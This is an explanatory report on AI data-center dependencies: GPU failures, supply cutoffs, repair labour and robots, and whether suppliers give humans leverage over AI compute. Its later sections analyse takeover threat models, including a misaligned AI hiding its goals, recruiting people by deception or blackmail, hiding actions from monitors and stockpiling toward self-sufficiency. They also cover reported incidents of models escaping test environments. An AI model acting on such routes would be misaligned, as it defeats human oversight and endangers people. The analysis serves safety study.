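
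Five hundred GPUs a month is 6,000 a year, which is how many two 100,000-GPU campuses would lose if 3% failed annually. Repairers cannot save every GPU, and some repairs need parts from other dead boards. Still, a ban on official service did not make the GPUs useless. The Decoder also cites industry claims that years of nonstop use have caused high failure rates. Repair firms mostly see broken GPUs, so their experience is poor evidence of how many GPUs still work.

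Chip plants may find it harder to do without official service. A US bill called the MATCH Act would end ASML's service, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China has more than 300 of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than EUV. IO+ reports a forecast that without service, the share of usable chips the plants produce could start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Congress has not passed the bill, and the Dutch government formally rejected it in November.

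Chinese companies have prepared for a cutoff. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, according to IO+. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) cites plans for Chinese companies to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If they worked as well as ASML's, those 25 would equal about 8% of the ASML machines already in the country.

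If ASML stopped serving a plant that made a campus's GPUs, the effects would take years to reach the campus. The plant might run normally for a year or more, and finished chips would take another six months to reach customers. The campus would have trouble replacing failed GPUs only after that, and its computing capacity would then decline at the rate its GPUs failed.

### Growth, replacement and falling behind

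A refusal to supply GPUs stops the campus from growing, prevents staff from replacing failed GPUs, and leaves the operator with older chips than its competitors have. The estimates below assume that the refusal works completely. The replacement figures count only GPU failures, at the 3% and 9% rates.

| Effect | When it begins | When it becomes large |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | Within weeks, once shipments already on the way have arrived | Immediately for an operator about to expand |
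| No replacement, no spares | 1% of computing lost after six weeks to four months | 10% lost after 14 months to three and a half years |
| No replacement, 10,000 spares for 100,000 GPUs | 1% lost after 14 months to three years and eight months | 10% lost after two to seven years |
| Older chips than competitors | When competitors install the next generation | Usually one to three years |

The speed of the last effect depends on how fast competitors grow. If a rival starts with the same amount of computing and doubles it every year, a campus that stays the same size will have half the rival's computing after one year and an eighth after three. The Hudson Institute says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

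Falling behind matters mainly to an operator that has to compete. Old GPUs can gain value in a shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of five-year-old servers with A100s has tripled, to as much as $82,000.

### Stocks, middlemen and in-house chips

The table is too pessimistic for an operator that can get chips despite the refusal. Smuggling is much more useful for replacing failed chips than for expanding a campus. Epoch AI mentions one black-market order for 2,000 GPUs. That would cover eight months of failures at a 100,000-GPU campus that loses 3% a year, but would expand the campus by only 2%.

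High prices also hinder expansion more than replacement. At $550,000 for an eight-GPU server, equipping a campus with 100,000 GPUs costs about $6.9 billion. At $3 million per server, replacing 3,000 GPUs a year would cost $1.1 billion, which a profitable operator might accept, but adding another 100,000 would cost $37.5 billion.

A single campus may find it harder to buy chips through intermediaries than buyers in China have. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, and many buyers share the cost of the smuggling network. If every supplier refused to sell to a campus in Texas, it would have to bring in GPUs while a hostile government that knew its location was watching. But a few thousand GPUs fit in several trucks, and inspectors would struggle to tell them from ordinary servers.

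Operators could also buy spares before a refusal or reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Google designs its own TPUs but still relies on outside manufacturers. Samsung controls more steps than most companies because it makes HBM, manufactures processors for other firms and does some of its own packaging, but it has to buy EUV machines from ASML. An operator that acquired a supplier, even Samsung, would still depend on others, though a refusal could take much longer to affect it.

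## Who carries out the repairs, and could robots take over?

People still do almost all the repairs at data centers. Robots patrol some buildings and move equipment, and in trials they have started to swap cables and clean connectors. They could plausibly take over most routine repairs at a single campus long before they could replace the people who make its chips and spare parts.

### What technicians do

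When a part fails, monitoring software usually detects the fault and creates a ticket with the part's location. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that most physical repairs at large cloud providers take days, though technicians finish urgent ones within hours.

When a network link goes bad, a technician usually first pulls out the optical transceiver, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This restarts the transceiver and can restore a corroded electrical contact, and the Microsoft team calls it surprisingly effective. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, because dirt there is a common cause of dropouts. A cable that carries 800 Gb/s may contain eight fibers, and the technician has to inspect each one. If cleaning doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the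 cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, the fault is probably in the network card or the switch.

Repairs can also cause new faults. Technicians often have to move other cables to reach the one they want, and the movement can make healthy links lose data.

To replace a server tray in a liquid-cooled rack, technicians disconnect its power, network and coolant, slide it out and install a spare. When a leak alarm goes off, someone has to find the wet joint, which may be behind other equipment. Other staff take coolant samples, change filters and service the pumps and chillers.

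Vendors' field engineers do some of the harder repairs, including most GPU board repairs on IBM's Vela cluster. Chiller manufacturers and contractors often send their own people to repair compressors, and US law requires technicians who handle refrigerant to be certified. A campus's job figures usually don't include these visiting workers.

Repairing computers probably accounts for only some of the hundreds of permanent jobs that Crusoe expects at its second Abilene campus. If a campus with 100,000 GPUs had to replace 3,000 to 9,000 a year, and each replacement took two technicians two hours (an invented figure), the work would take 12,000 to 36,000 hours of labor a year. That would require 7 to 20 technicians, each working 230 eight-hour shifts a year.

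Network links would add to the work. If each GPU depends on five transceivers, and each transceiver drops out once every 300,000 hours, as Borrill's industry slide assumes, the campus would have about 40 dropouts a day. If technicians spent half an hour reseating a transceiver after each dropout, the campus would need four more of them. A few dozen technicians might be enough for the electronics, even with extra people for night shifts and harder faults. Cooling, security and the installation of new equipment probably account for many of the other jobs.

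### Leaving failed parts in place

An operator can avoid many repairs by switching off equipment that fails. Microsoft tested this approach in Project Natick, which put a sealed data center on the seabed.

In 2018, after a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, Microsoft lowered a steel tube of servers 117 feet (36 meters) into the sea off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The tube was filled with dry nitrogen, and the cold sea cooled the servers. Microsoft planned to run them for up to five years without maintenance, according to its project site. Nobody could reach the servers to repair them, so any that failed stayed off.

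DCD, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft left 855 servers unattended in an underwater tube for 25 months and eight days and kept another 135 in an ordinary data center for comparison. Microsoft gives the number underwater as 864. Six of the underwater servers failed, as did eight of those on land. That is about 0.3% a year underwater and 2.8% on land, so the underwater rate was roughly one-eighth the land rate. With only 14 failures in total, the true land rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 times the underwater rate, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

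The reason is less certain. Project members told Microsoft that the main causes were probably the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the lack of people to bump the equipment. The company also pointed to the steady temperature outside. All three conditions differed from those on land, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A sealed container might have prevented the sulfur corrosion that ruined many of Titan's GPUs, if nothing inside it gave off sulfur. Keeping people out also prevents some accidents. Staff errors started the cooling failure that halted trading at CME, although staff then had to repair the damage.

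Microsoft raised the tube in 2020 and planned to recycle it. The company later confirmed to DCD that the project was no longer active. "My team worked on it, and it worked," said Noelle Walsh, who headed its data-center operations, but she said she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, says in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that owners cannot easily upgrade the equipment. A Chinese company, Highlander, has since put a commercial data center on the seabed off Hainan.

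Leaving failed parts in place is harder in an AI cluster than in Natick. Hong and colleagues point out that one failed link or memory module can take a significant part of a GPU cluster offline, and that a spare for every link or module would be too expensive and use too much energy. If sealing IBM's Vela servers in nitrogen had cut their crash rate to one-eighth, 86% would have remained in service after five years without repairs, instead of 30%. But Natick does not show that GPUs would benefit that much, and a campus on land would still have pumps and chillers that need service.

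### What data-center robots did in 2025 and 2026

The robots now established in data centers mostly watch or carry things. Fortune (2026) describes four-legged robots that patrol the buildings. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) also lists environmental sensing and remote assistance as uses for robots. Meta uses robots to move racks and take inventory. The inventory robot's camera cannot tell red indicator lights from green ones, according to tbreak, so people still have to do some inspections.

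Trials of actual repairs are newer. Most of the public detail about Meta's trials comes from a WIRED report, which other outlets summarized, including TechRepublic in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page about its robotics group, shows the company's laboratory demonstrations. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Analog Devices trained a robot arm to do a similar task, cleaning a fiber connector, and published its success rates.

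| Task | Operator | Status | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a computer's power button on command | Meta | In use | No success rate |
| Swap network cables | Meta, Altoona, Iowa | Trial since June 2025 | Slower than technicians |
| Reseat server components | Meta, New Albany, Ohio | Trial | Slower than technicians |
| Remove and replace every connector on a GB200 GPU switch | Microsoft | Demonstration | "High success rate", without a figure |
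| Unplug, clean and reinsert one fiber connector | Analog Devices | Laboratory test | About 54% to 65% of attempts completed |

The last figure differs from the 76% score that He and colleagues give, because they counted each successful grasp and each successful insertion in 48 attempts, then divided the total by 96. A score of 76% means 73 successes. The better setups grasped the connector in 42 to 47 attempts, so the best one must have completed only 26 to 31 insertions. Cleaning always worked once the robot had grasped the connector.

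This was also the easiest version of the task. All the neighboring ports were empty, partly because the robot's two-fingered gripper could not work among tightly packed connectors. The robot failed when someone removed a red block from the background, and again when the cable along its arm hung differently. The team fixed the first problem by cropping the camera images, but a working data center would have many more such small changes.

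Microsoft has concentrated on robots that can work among crowded cables. In one demonstration, a robot arm slides a chopstick-like tool between the cables to make a gap, and another arm inserts a transceiver. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that builds a 3D model of the cables and plans how to push them aside. Another prototype separates a transceiver from its fiber, then inspects and cleans both. It can inspect eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, though the whole job takes a few minutes. If a part still looks dirty, the machine requests human help.

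Meta's robots may have to stop to recharge, they struggle with cables on the floor, and they need people to open doors for them. Meta has also found that robots are not yet suited to the extensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Techstrong.it. One worker guessed that robots could replace 80% of the work, but reports differ on what the guess covered. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* applies it to technicians in general, while tbreak says it concerned some workloads and assumed that a cable-swapping robot would succeed.

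### Building a campus that robots can repair

Operators could make repairs easier for robots by changing the equipment. SoftBank (2025) has developed a server rack without cables, in which a robot can install or replace a server by pushing it into place. That would remove much of the work that is difficult for Meta's and Microsoft's robots.

Designers of data centers in space have to go further with automation, because they cannot easily send a technician. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* proposes putting computers, storage and transceivers in standard cartridges. A machine like an automated library would remove a failed cartridge, insert a new one and test its connections. Crawling robots would carry parts, and at least two fixed arms could normally reach each critical part, so one could take over if the other failed. A campus on the ground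 could use the same idea.

Neither group favors a humanoid robot. Hong and colleagues prefer many small machines, which they say are cheaper to build and easier to repair. They define five levels of automation, from 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. They designed their prototypes for levels 2 and 3, where robots handle particular tasks with some human supervision. The team expects a fully automated data center to take many years.

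### Self-sufficient AI

A fully automated campus would still be far from what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, calls a self-sufficient AI population. She means AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power supplies behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides maintaining their equipment, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct new buildings.

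Cotra wrote in early 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Her definition requires the machines to be in place, not just AI capable of running them. If AI could operate a power plant but people still maintained it, the population might not survive those people's deaths. She expects AI to take over such work within a couple of years of becoming capable of it, because AI companies and chipmakers would have strong reasons to automate quickly.

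Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, sees a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss why their forecasts are so far apart.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robot bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra thinks inadequate software is the main reason they aren't very useful. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks robots' hands are also a serious problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

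Recent experiments support both of them. Analog Devices' robot failed because of a missing red block, a software problem, but it also needed empty ports because its gripper was simple. *Contact Harness* (2026) describes a robot that plugged in connectors in 136 of 150 trials. Some small plugs slipped between its fingers, and it could not grip harder without damaging its touch sensor. The 91% success rate shows that today's robot hands can do useful work, but failing to plug in about one cable in eleven would be unacceptable for a human technician.

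Robots may not need better hands if the equipment changes. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines, for example with bigger knobs. SoftBank's rack is one such redesign.

Durability worries Lee more. A prototype may work for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If a campus had 50 such robots and each repair took another robot a full day, about a seventh of the fleet would always be busy fixing the rest. The campus would then depend on robot parts instead of technicians, and would use 2,600 motors a year, almost as many as the 3,000 GPUs it would lose at the lower failure rate.

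Lee also doubts that robots will spread as quickly as their early performance suggests. Six years before the debate, he visited the sidewalk-delivery company Starship and thought its robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Once there is a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots that he thinks might be needed. If robot production were doubling every year, Cotra would expect that growth to continue. She also doesn't rely only on humanoids, since highly intelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, though this is much more speculative.

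### Skills that nobody has written down

Robots would also have to know how to make the repairs. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

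Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn as people do, by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee is unsure how profitable the automation would be. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly when a machine breaks, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a shortage of trained workers is a recurring problem when the United States tries to bring chipmaking back.

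Despite attempts to cut off China, repair firms there learned to fix Nvidia GPUs without Nvidia's help, so repair skills can spread beyond the manufacturer. Chip plants may find it harder to do without ASML's engineers. Neither case shows whether AI could learn the work.

### One campus and the industries that supply it

A data center is a good place to introduce repair robots. It has thousands of similar machines on flat floors, and one operator can choose the equipment and keep spares nearby. People can still handle the rare jobs. If robots did 95% of the repairs, the campus might need only a few technicians on each shift, but its number of working GPUs would still fall every year unless someone delivered new ones.

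The industries that make those GPUs are much more varied. Lee mentions mines, logging, and workers who climb poles or enter crawl spaces to connect fiber. Even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there for the other 1%. The small tasks left to people can easily matter. In a factory trial, Neuromeka's motor production line in Pohang, South Korea, used a robot to insert cables, but *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that it stopped twice because a person had forgotten to load them.

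Cotra therefore also considers a weaker milestone, in which AI depends on a small number of people without special skills. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would direct their work. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand she suggests. He also doubts that people would accept this arrangement, and hopes they wouldn't.

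Cotra guesses that today's AI systems already depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 10 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave 100,000 people, and getting down to 1,000 would require automating 99.99%. Nobody in the debate has a reliable count, and Cotra wants researchers to map which supply chain jobs people still do.

Cotra and Lee would also look for different signs of progress. Cotra would count any automation that replaces people in the supply chain, including specialized machines. Lee would look especially for humanoids, since he expects specialized robots to keep needing people for the last few tasks. A fleet of small repair robots at a data center would therefore support Cotra's forecast more than it would weaken Lee's.

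## Do these dependencies give humans leverage over the compute?

Human suppliers have leverage over some AI campuses, but only in some kinds of dispute. A water utility could probably stop a campus with cooling towers within days, but almost no supplier could stop a three-month training run at a closed-loop campus by refusing to sell to the campus. Suppliers have no practical leverage over an AI system that quietly pays for what it needs, because they have no reason to refuse.

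Withholding a supply gives humans leverage only if four conditions hold together:

1. The campus needs the supply for the work in question.
2. Its stocks and substitutes run out soon enough to matter.
3. The people who hold the supply can withhold it, and will.
4. The loss takes effect before the other side gets what it wants.

The last condition can be written as

d + t < g,

where d is the delay before the supply stops, t is the time to effect after that, and g is the time the other side still needs. The delay includes noticing the problem, deciding to act and, often, winning in court. A threat can work sooner, because an operator may give in before it loses any computing, but it has to believe that the supplier would carry out the threat and that the loss would come in time.

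The table applies the conditions to the main supplies, using the estimates from earlier sections.

| Supply | Time to effect | Substitutes | Who holds it | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water for cooling towers | 54 hours for 100 MW of heat with a 10,000 cubic meter tank | Ponds, wells, treated sewage, less computing | Usually one city utility | Need: the operator can choose dry cooling when it builds |
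| Water for closed loops | Probably years | A few tanker trucks | Utility or any water hauler | Need |
| Cooling service | None until something breaks, then minutes to months | Spare machines, in-house technicians | Chiller makers, contractors, rental firms | Timing: it depends on an accident |
| Long-haul fiber | Immediate for users and cross-campus training | Other routes, satellites, microwave links, vehicles | Carriers, or the operator itself | Need: a job inside one campus can continue |
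| Replacement GPUs | 10% of computing lost after 14 months to three and a half years, without spares | Spares, salvage, resale | Nvidia, server makers, dealers | Timing |
| Pumps, power supplies, transceivers | Months to years | Spares, other brands, adapted parts | Dozens of companies | Refusal: too many sellers |
| Technicians | About 10% of servers out after five months, if cooling keeps working | New staff, some robots, leaving dead machines off | The workers and their employers | Refusal: a few dozen people may be enough |

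Water for cooling towers comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because losing it affects the campus quickly and the campus usually has one main supplier.

### An operator that defies a government

Suppose a government orders a company to stop a training run at a campus with its own power, and the company refuses. The run has 60 days left. The campus produces 100 MW of heat, and its cooling towers have a full tank that holds enough water for 54 hours.

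The government knows where the campus is, and the water utility obeys court orders. If a court order to cut off the water takes 14 days to obtain, the water runs out on about day 16 and the run stops. A pond that holds a month's water would delay this to day 44, still before the run would finish. The company could finish the run with a pond twice that size, about 6.6 hectares (16 acres), or with a closed cooling loop and air-cooled chillers. If Nvidia refused to ship new GPUs, that would have almost no effect within 60 days.

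The fourteen-day figure is invented, and the legal process could take much longer. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) examines how US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If private companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also struggle to locate the system, and on-site backup power might keep it running, as it kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

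Those findings are about electricity, but an order to cut off water would probably raise similar legal questions. For a campus with its own power, water may also be the better target, because disconnecting it from the grid would have no effect.

The government's leverage also depends on what the company wants. If it wants revenue from answering users' questions, carriers could cut off most of that revenue within minutes of an order by disconnecting the campus. But if it wants the finished model, disconnection would barely slow training, and someone could carry the model out on a single drive.

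A government that can make suppliers stop serving a campus can usually also send police there, which would work whatever cooling the campus uses. Control over supplies is therefore more useful when the campus is in another country. But then the government has to stop foreign companies and smugglers from supplying the campus instead, and US export controls have only partly succeeded at this.

Several lawmakers want governments to have a more direct power to shut down AI. In July 2026 two US congressmen introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (2026). In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers that would include shutting down data centers, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The British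 government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Another British proposal comes closer to withholding supplies by law. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel MP introduced in September, would ban AI systems capable of neutralizing or circumventing human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict the resources that developers could use to build them, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such a law could make suppliers act together, but it would still work slowly against a campus that already had its chips.

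An Australian bill illustrates that limit. It would pause construction of new AI data centers but would not automatically stop existing ones, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026). Its separate requirement for shutdown mechanisms in advanced AI systems would have more effect on machines already running. Neither measure has become law. Colgan and colleagues find that current US proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

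### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

An operator can choose to stop without pressure from suppliers. OpenAI twice chose to pause some of its most advanced work in 2026, though no supplier had withheld water, chips or anything else.

The August pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety work.

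In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also decided when to end the pause. It said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified those fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

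These pauses show that a developer can interrupt valuable training when it judges the risk too high, but they aren't evidence that anyone else could have made OpenAI pause.

### A misaligned AI that pays its bills

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Suppose one runs on the same 100 MW campus, hides its goals from the staff and keeps earning money for the company. It still needs water, replacement parts and technicians, and the tank would still last only 54 hours if the utility closed the valve. That dependency could stop a defiant company, but it gives nobody leverage here because the utility and other suppliers see only a good customer and have no reason to cut off the campus.

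Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes on his blog, Cold Takes, how AIs without bodies could build on this position. He assumes that they have roughly human abilities and can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

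An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each copy of the AI needs about 10¹⁴, as Karnofsky assumes, a campus with 100,000 H100s could run about a million copies at full efficiency. His assumption is optimistic, at a tenth of the central estimate in the report he relies on. With the central estimate, the campus could run about 100,000 copies.

These AIs could earn money through trading and research, then recruit people with deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later. The recruits could rent servers and buy property for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Since people would officially own the site, the authorities might have trouble recognizing the danger. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and make it look as though they were still doing their assigned work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise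 suggests that a rogue AI without good enough robots could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks.

The AIs would still depend on the people they hire, because a headquarters would need cooling, repairs and spare parts like any other campus. But the AIs would have removed the suppliers' reason to refuse, and while supplies continued they could stockpile parts or buy a site with dry cooling.

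The fewer people they need, the more easily they could keep this up. In her debate with Lee, Cotra argues that once AI depends on only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. The electronics on one campus might need only a few dozen technicians. Paying 50 of them $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, less than 1% of what it costs to equip a campus with 100,000 GPUs. Bribing the whole chip industry would cost more, but a paying customer would not need to bribe it.

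The plan depends on secrecy, and the evidence on how well an AI could keep a secret is mixed. METR and Redwood found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. In its own later tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Outside suppliers would probably notice less than either group of evaluators. For example, the county that supplied QTS in Georgia overlooked even water that it had supplied without billing for it.

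*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that sometimes fail and need humans to restore them. This dependence can favor AIs that benefit humans, but only if people preferentially restore those AIs. If suppliers notice nothing and their technicians repair every customer's servers in the same way, a misaligned AI benefits as much as an aligned one. The advantage for AIs that benefit humans also shrinks as AIs invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can help only a small fraction of them.

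### An AI in open conflict with humans

Once an AI system openly attacked people, nearly every supplier would have a reason to stop supplying it, but their ability to do so would depend on who controlled the equipment. If humans held the waterworks, they could shut off the supply, and the campus with cooling towers would again have only 54 hours of stored water. If the AI's allies held the waterworks, humans might have to take them by force before they could close the valve.

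Humans would have faster options than waiting for supplies to run out. Karnofsky acknowledges that they could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most servers, so he thinks AIs would try to establish protected headquarters before revealing their goals. The AIs could then spread across several sites, some of them underground, and acquire enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate.

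A commenter on Karnofsky's essay doubted that people would hesitate for long. The commenter argued that factions in a civil war have competing interests, but an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have a strong incentive to unite against it. They conceded that humanity has a mixed record of working together on global problems. Whether people unite matters a great deal for leverage, because one country or company that kept supplying the AIs could undermine everyone else's refusal.

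The length of the conflict would determine which supplies mattered. Without new parts, a campus would lose 1% to 2% of its GPUs to ordinary failures in three months and 14% to 36% in five years, and battle damage could make the losses far worse. A blockade of chips would therefore be more useful in a long siege, while cutting off a cooling tower's water could matter in the first week.

Cutting the fiber could help sooner, even at a campus with dry coolers. If humans also found the campus's wireless links, they could cut the AI off from most of the robots, recruits and hacked computers it was directing in other places.

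### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

The most extreme form of open conflict would end human labor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, an AI that did this would probably doom itself too.

The argument starts from the fact that AI now needs people to run the power plants, replace broken equipment and make the replacements. GPUs last about five to seven years, according to the post, and making new ones takes the kind of unwritten knowledge that Lee describes. An AI that killed the engineers who have this knowledge would destroy the system that sustains it, so an AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason not to kill them.

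The post answers four objections:

- The AI might be able to work out how to run the supply chain. It would then be staking its future on skills it had never tried.
- It could test those skills first. People would find it much easier to notice an AI manufacturing chips or running a power grid than to notice one lying about its goals.
- It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills. That means controlling many specialists in many countries, which is harder than persuading a small group.
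- It might not care about its own survival. But an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power in the first place. The post accepts that murder-suicide would remain a possible danger.

Today's AI systems clearly depend on people, so the post makes a strong case for the first of the four conditions for leverage. But it describes an unusual kind of withholding, because the people would be dead and unable to refuse or bargain. The supplies would stop automatically, which would protect people only if the AI foresaw the stoppage and cared about it. An AI that could achieve its goal in a week would lose little if its chips wore out five years later.

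One commenter on the post agrees that an AI would need humans for more than zero days, but says the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers how the AI might try to solve them, and so misses obvious partial remedies. The commenter suggests imagining a person with the influence that AIs might soon have, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, who wanted to keep an AI running without people. That officer could approve orders for spare pumps, dry coolers and repair robots without raising suspicion.

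Existing hardware is another partial remedy, since an AI that outlived humanity would inherit every GPU in the world's warehouses. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong would alone replace 67 years of failures at a campus that lost 9,000 GPUs a year, if it used compatible servers and its failure rate stayed constant. The lack of new chips might therefore not matter for decades. But someone or something would still have to bring the GPUs from Hong Kong, install them, and keep the pumps and power supplies working, so the lack of people to do repairs would matter much sooner than the post's five to seven years.

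In an online discussion of such scenarios, another commenter thought an AI would avoid this problem by preparing first. It would need at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. The commenter expected this to be difficult within a year because suitable robots would be scarce, but much easier once AI was more integrated into the economy. A few dozen such robots could plausibly do most of one campus's electronics repairs. They would also need robots that could mine metals and make motors, or enough parts to last until they had built those robots.

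These replies suggest that the AI is less likely to destroy itself suddenly, but also that it would have to prepare for some time before killing anyone, and people could detect it during that time. The AI Impacts argument therefore better supports the claim that an AI would become self-sufficient before causing human extinction than the claim that humans are safe.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the US research organization RAND, examines three scenarios in which AI uses nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering to cause human extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade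 people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without human support.

An AI trying to cause human extinction would need to carry on without people because extinction is so hard to achieve. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would need to keep pursuing survivors after society had begun to collapse. Its suppliers would disappear before it finished, which would hinder it unless it had large stocks or no longer needed people.

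But Vermeer's requirement that the AI persuade people to help also supports Karnofsky's argument, because people could supply labor and equipment during the earlier stages without understanding what they were helping to do. The RAND team thought developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, even unintentionally. The four requirements apply only to literal extinction, so an AI aiming to control living people could succeed without meeting all of them.

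### Control without self-sufficiency

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret.

If every water worker and technician in that situation stopped work together, campuses with cooling towers would shut down within days. Organizing this would be difficult, because a technician who refuses alone would lose their job or suffer something worse, and the AIs could easily replace one person. A strike by a few irreplaceable specialists would be more dangerous to the AIs, so they would have good reason to train substitutes and stockpile supplies.

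Cotra's scenario therefore weakens the AI Impacts argument without contradicting it. AIs may need living humans but could still rule them, as a government can rule subjects it depends on for food. That dependence would give people some protection against extinction but much less against losing control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a gradual path to a similar result. Companies delegate decisions to AI because their competitors do, and then need more AI to keep up with the pace. Eventually, nobody can separate AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse. Human suppliers might still be able to withhold what a campus needs, but they would depend on its work.

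Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that delegation alone does not mean people have permanently lost control, because they may keep effective decision rights and other ways to do the work. For example, a hospital that can return to its older software can tolerate a shutdown that would endanger patients at one that cannot. Such alternatives leave people freer to use what leverage they have.

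### How long a bargaining position lasts

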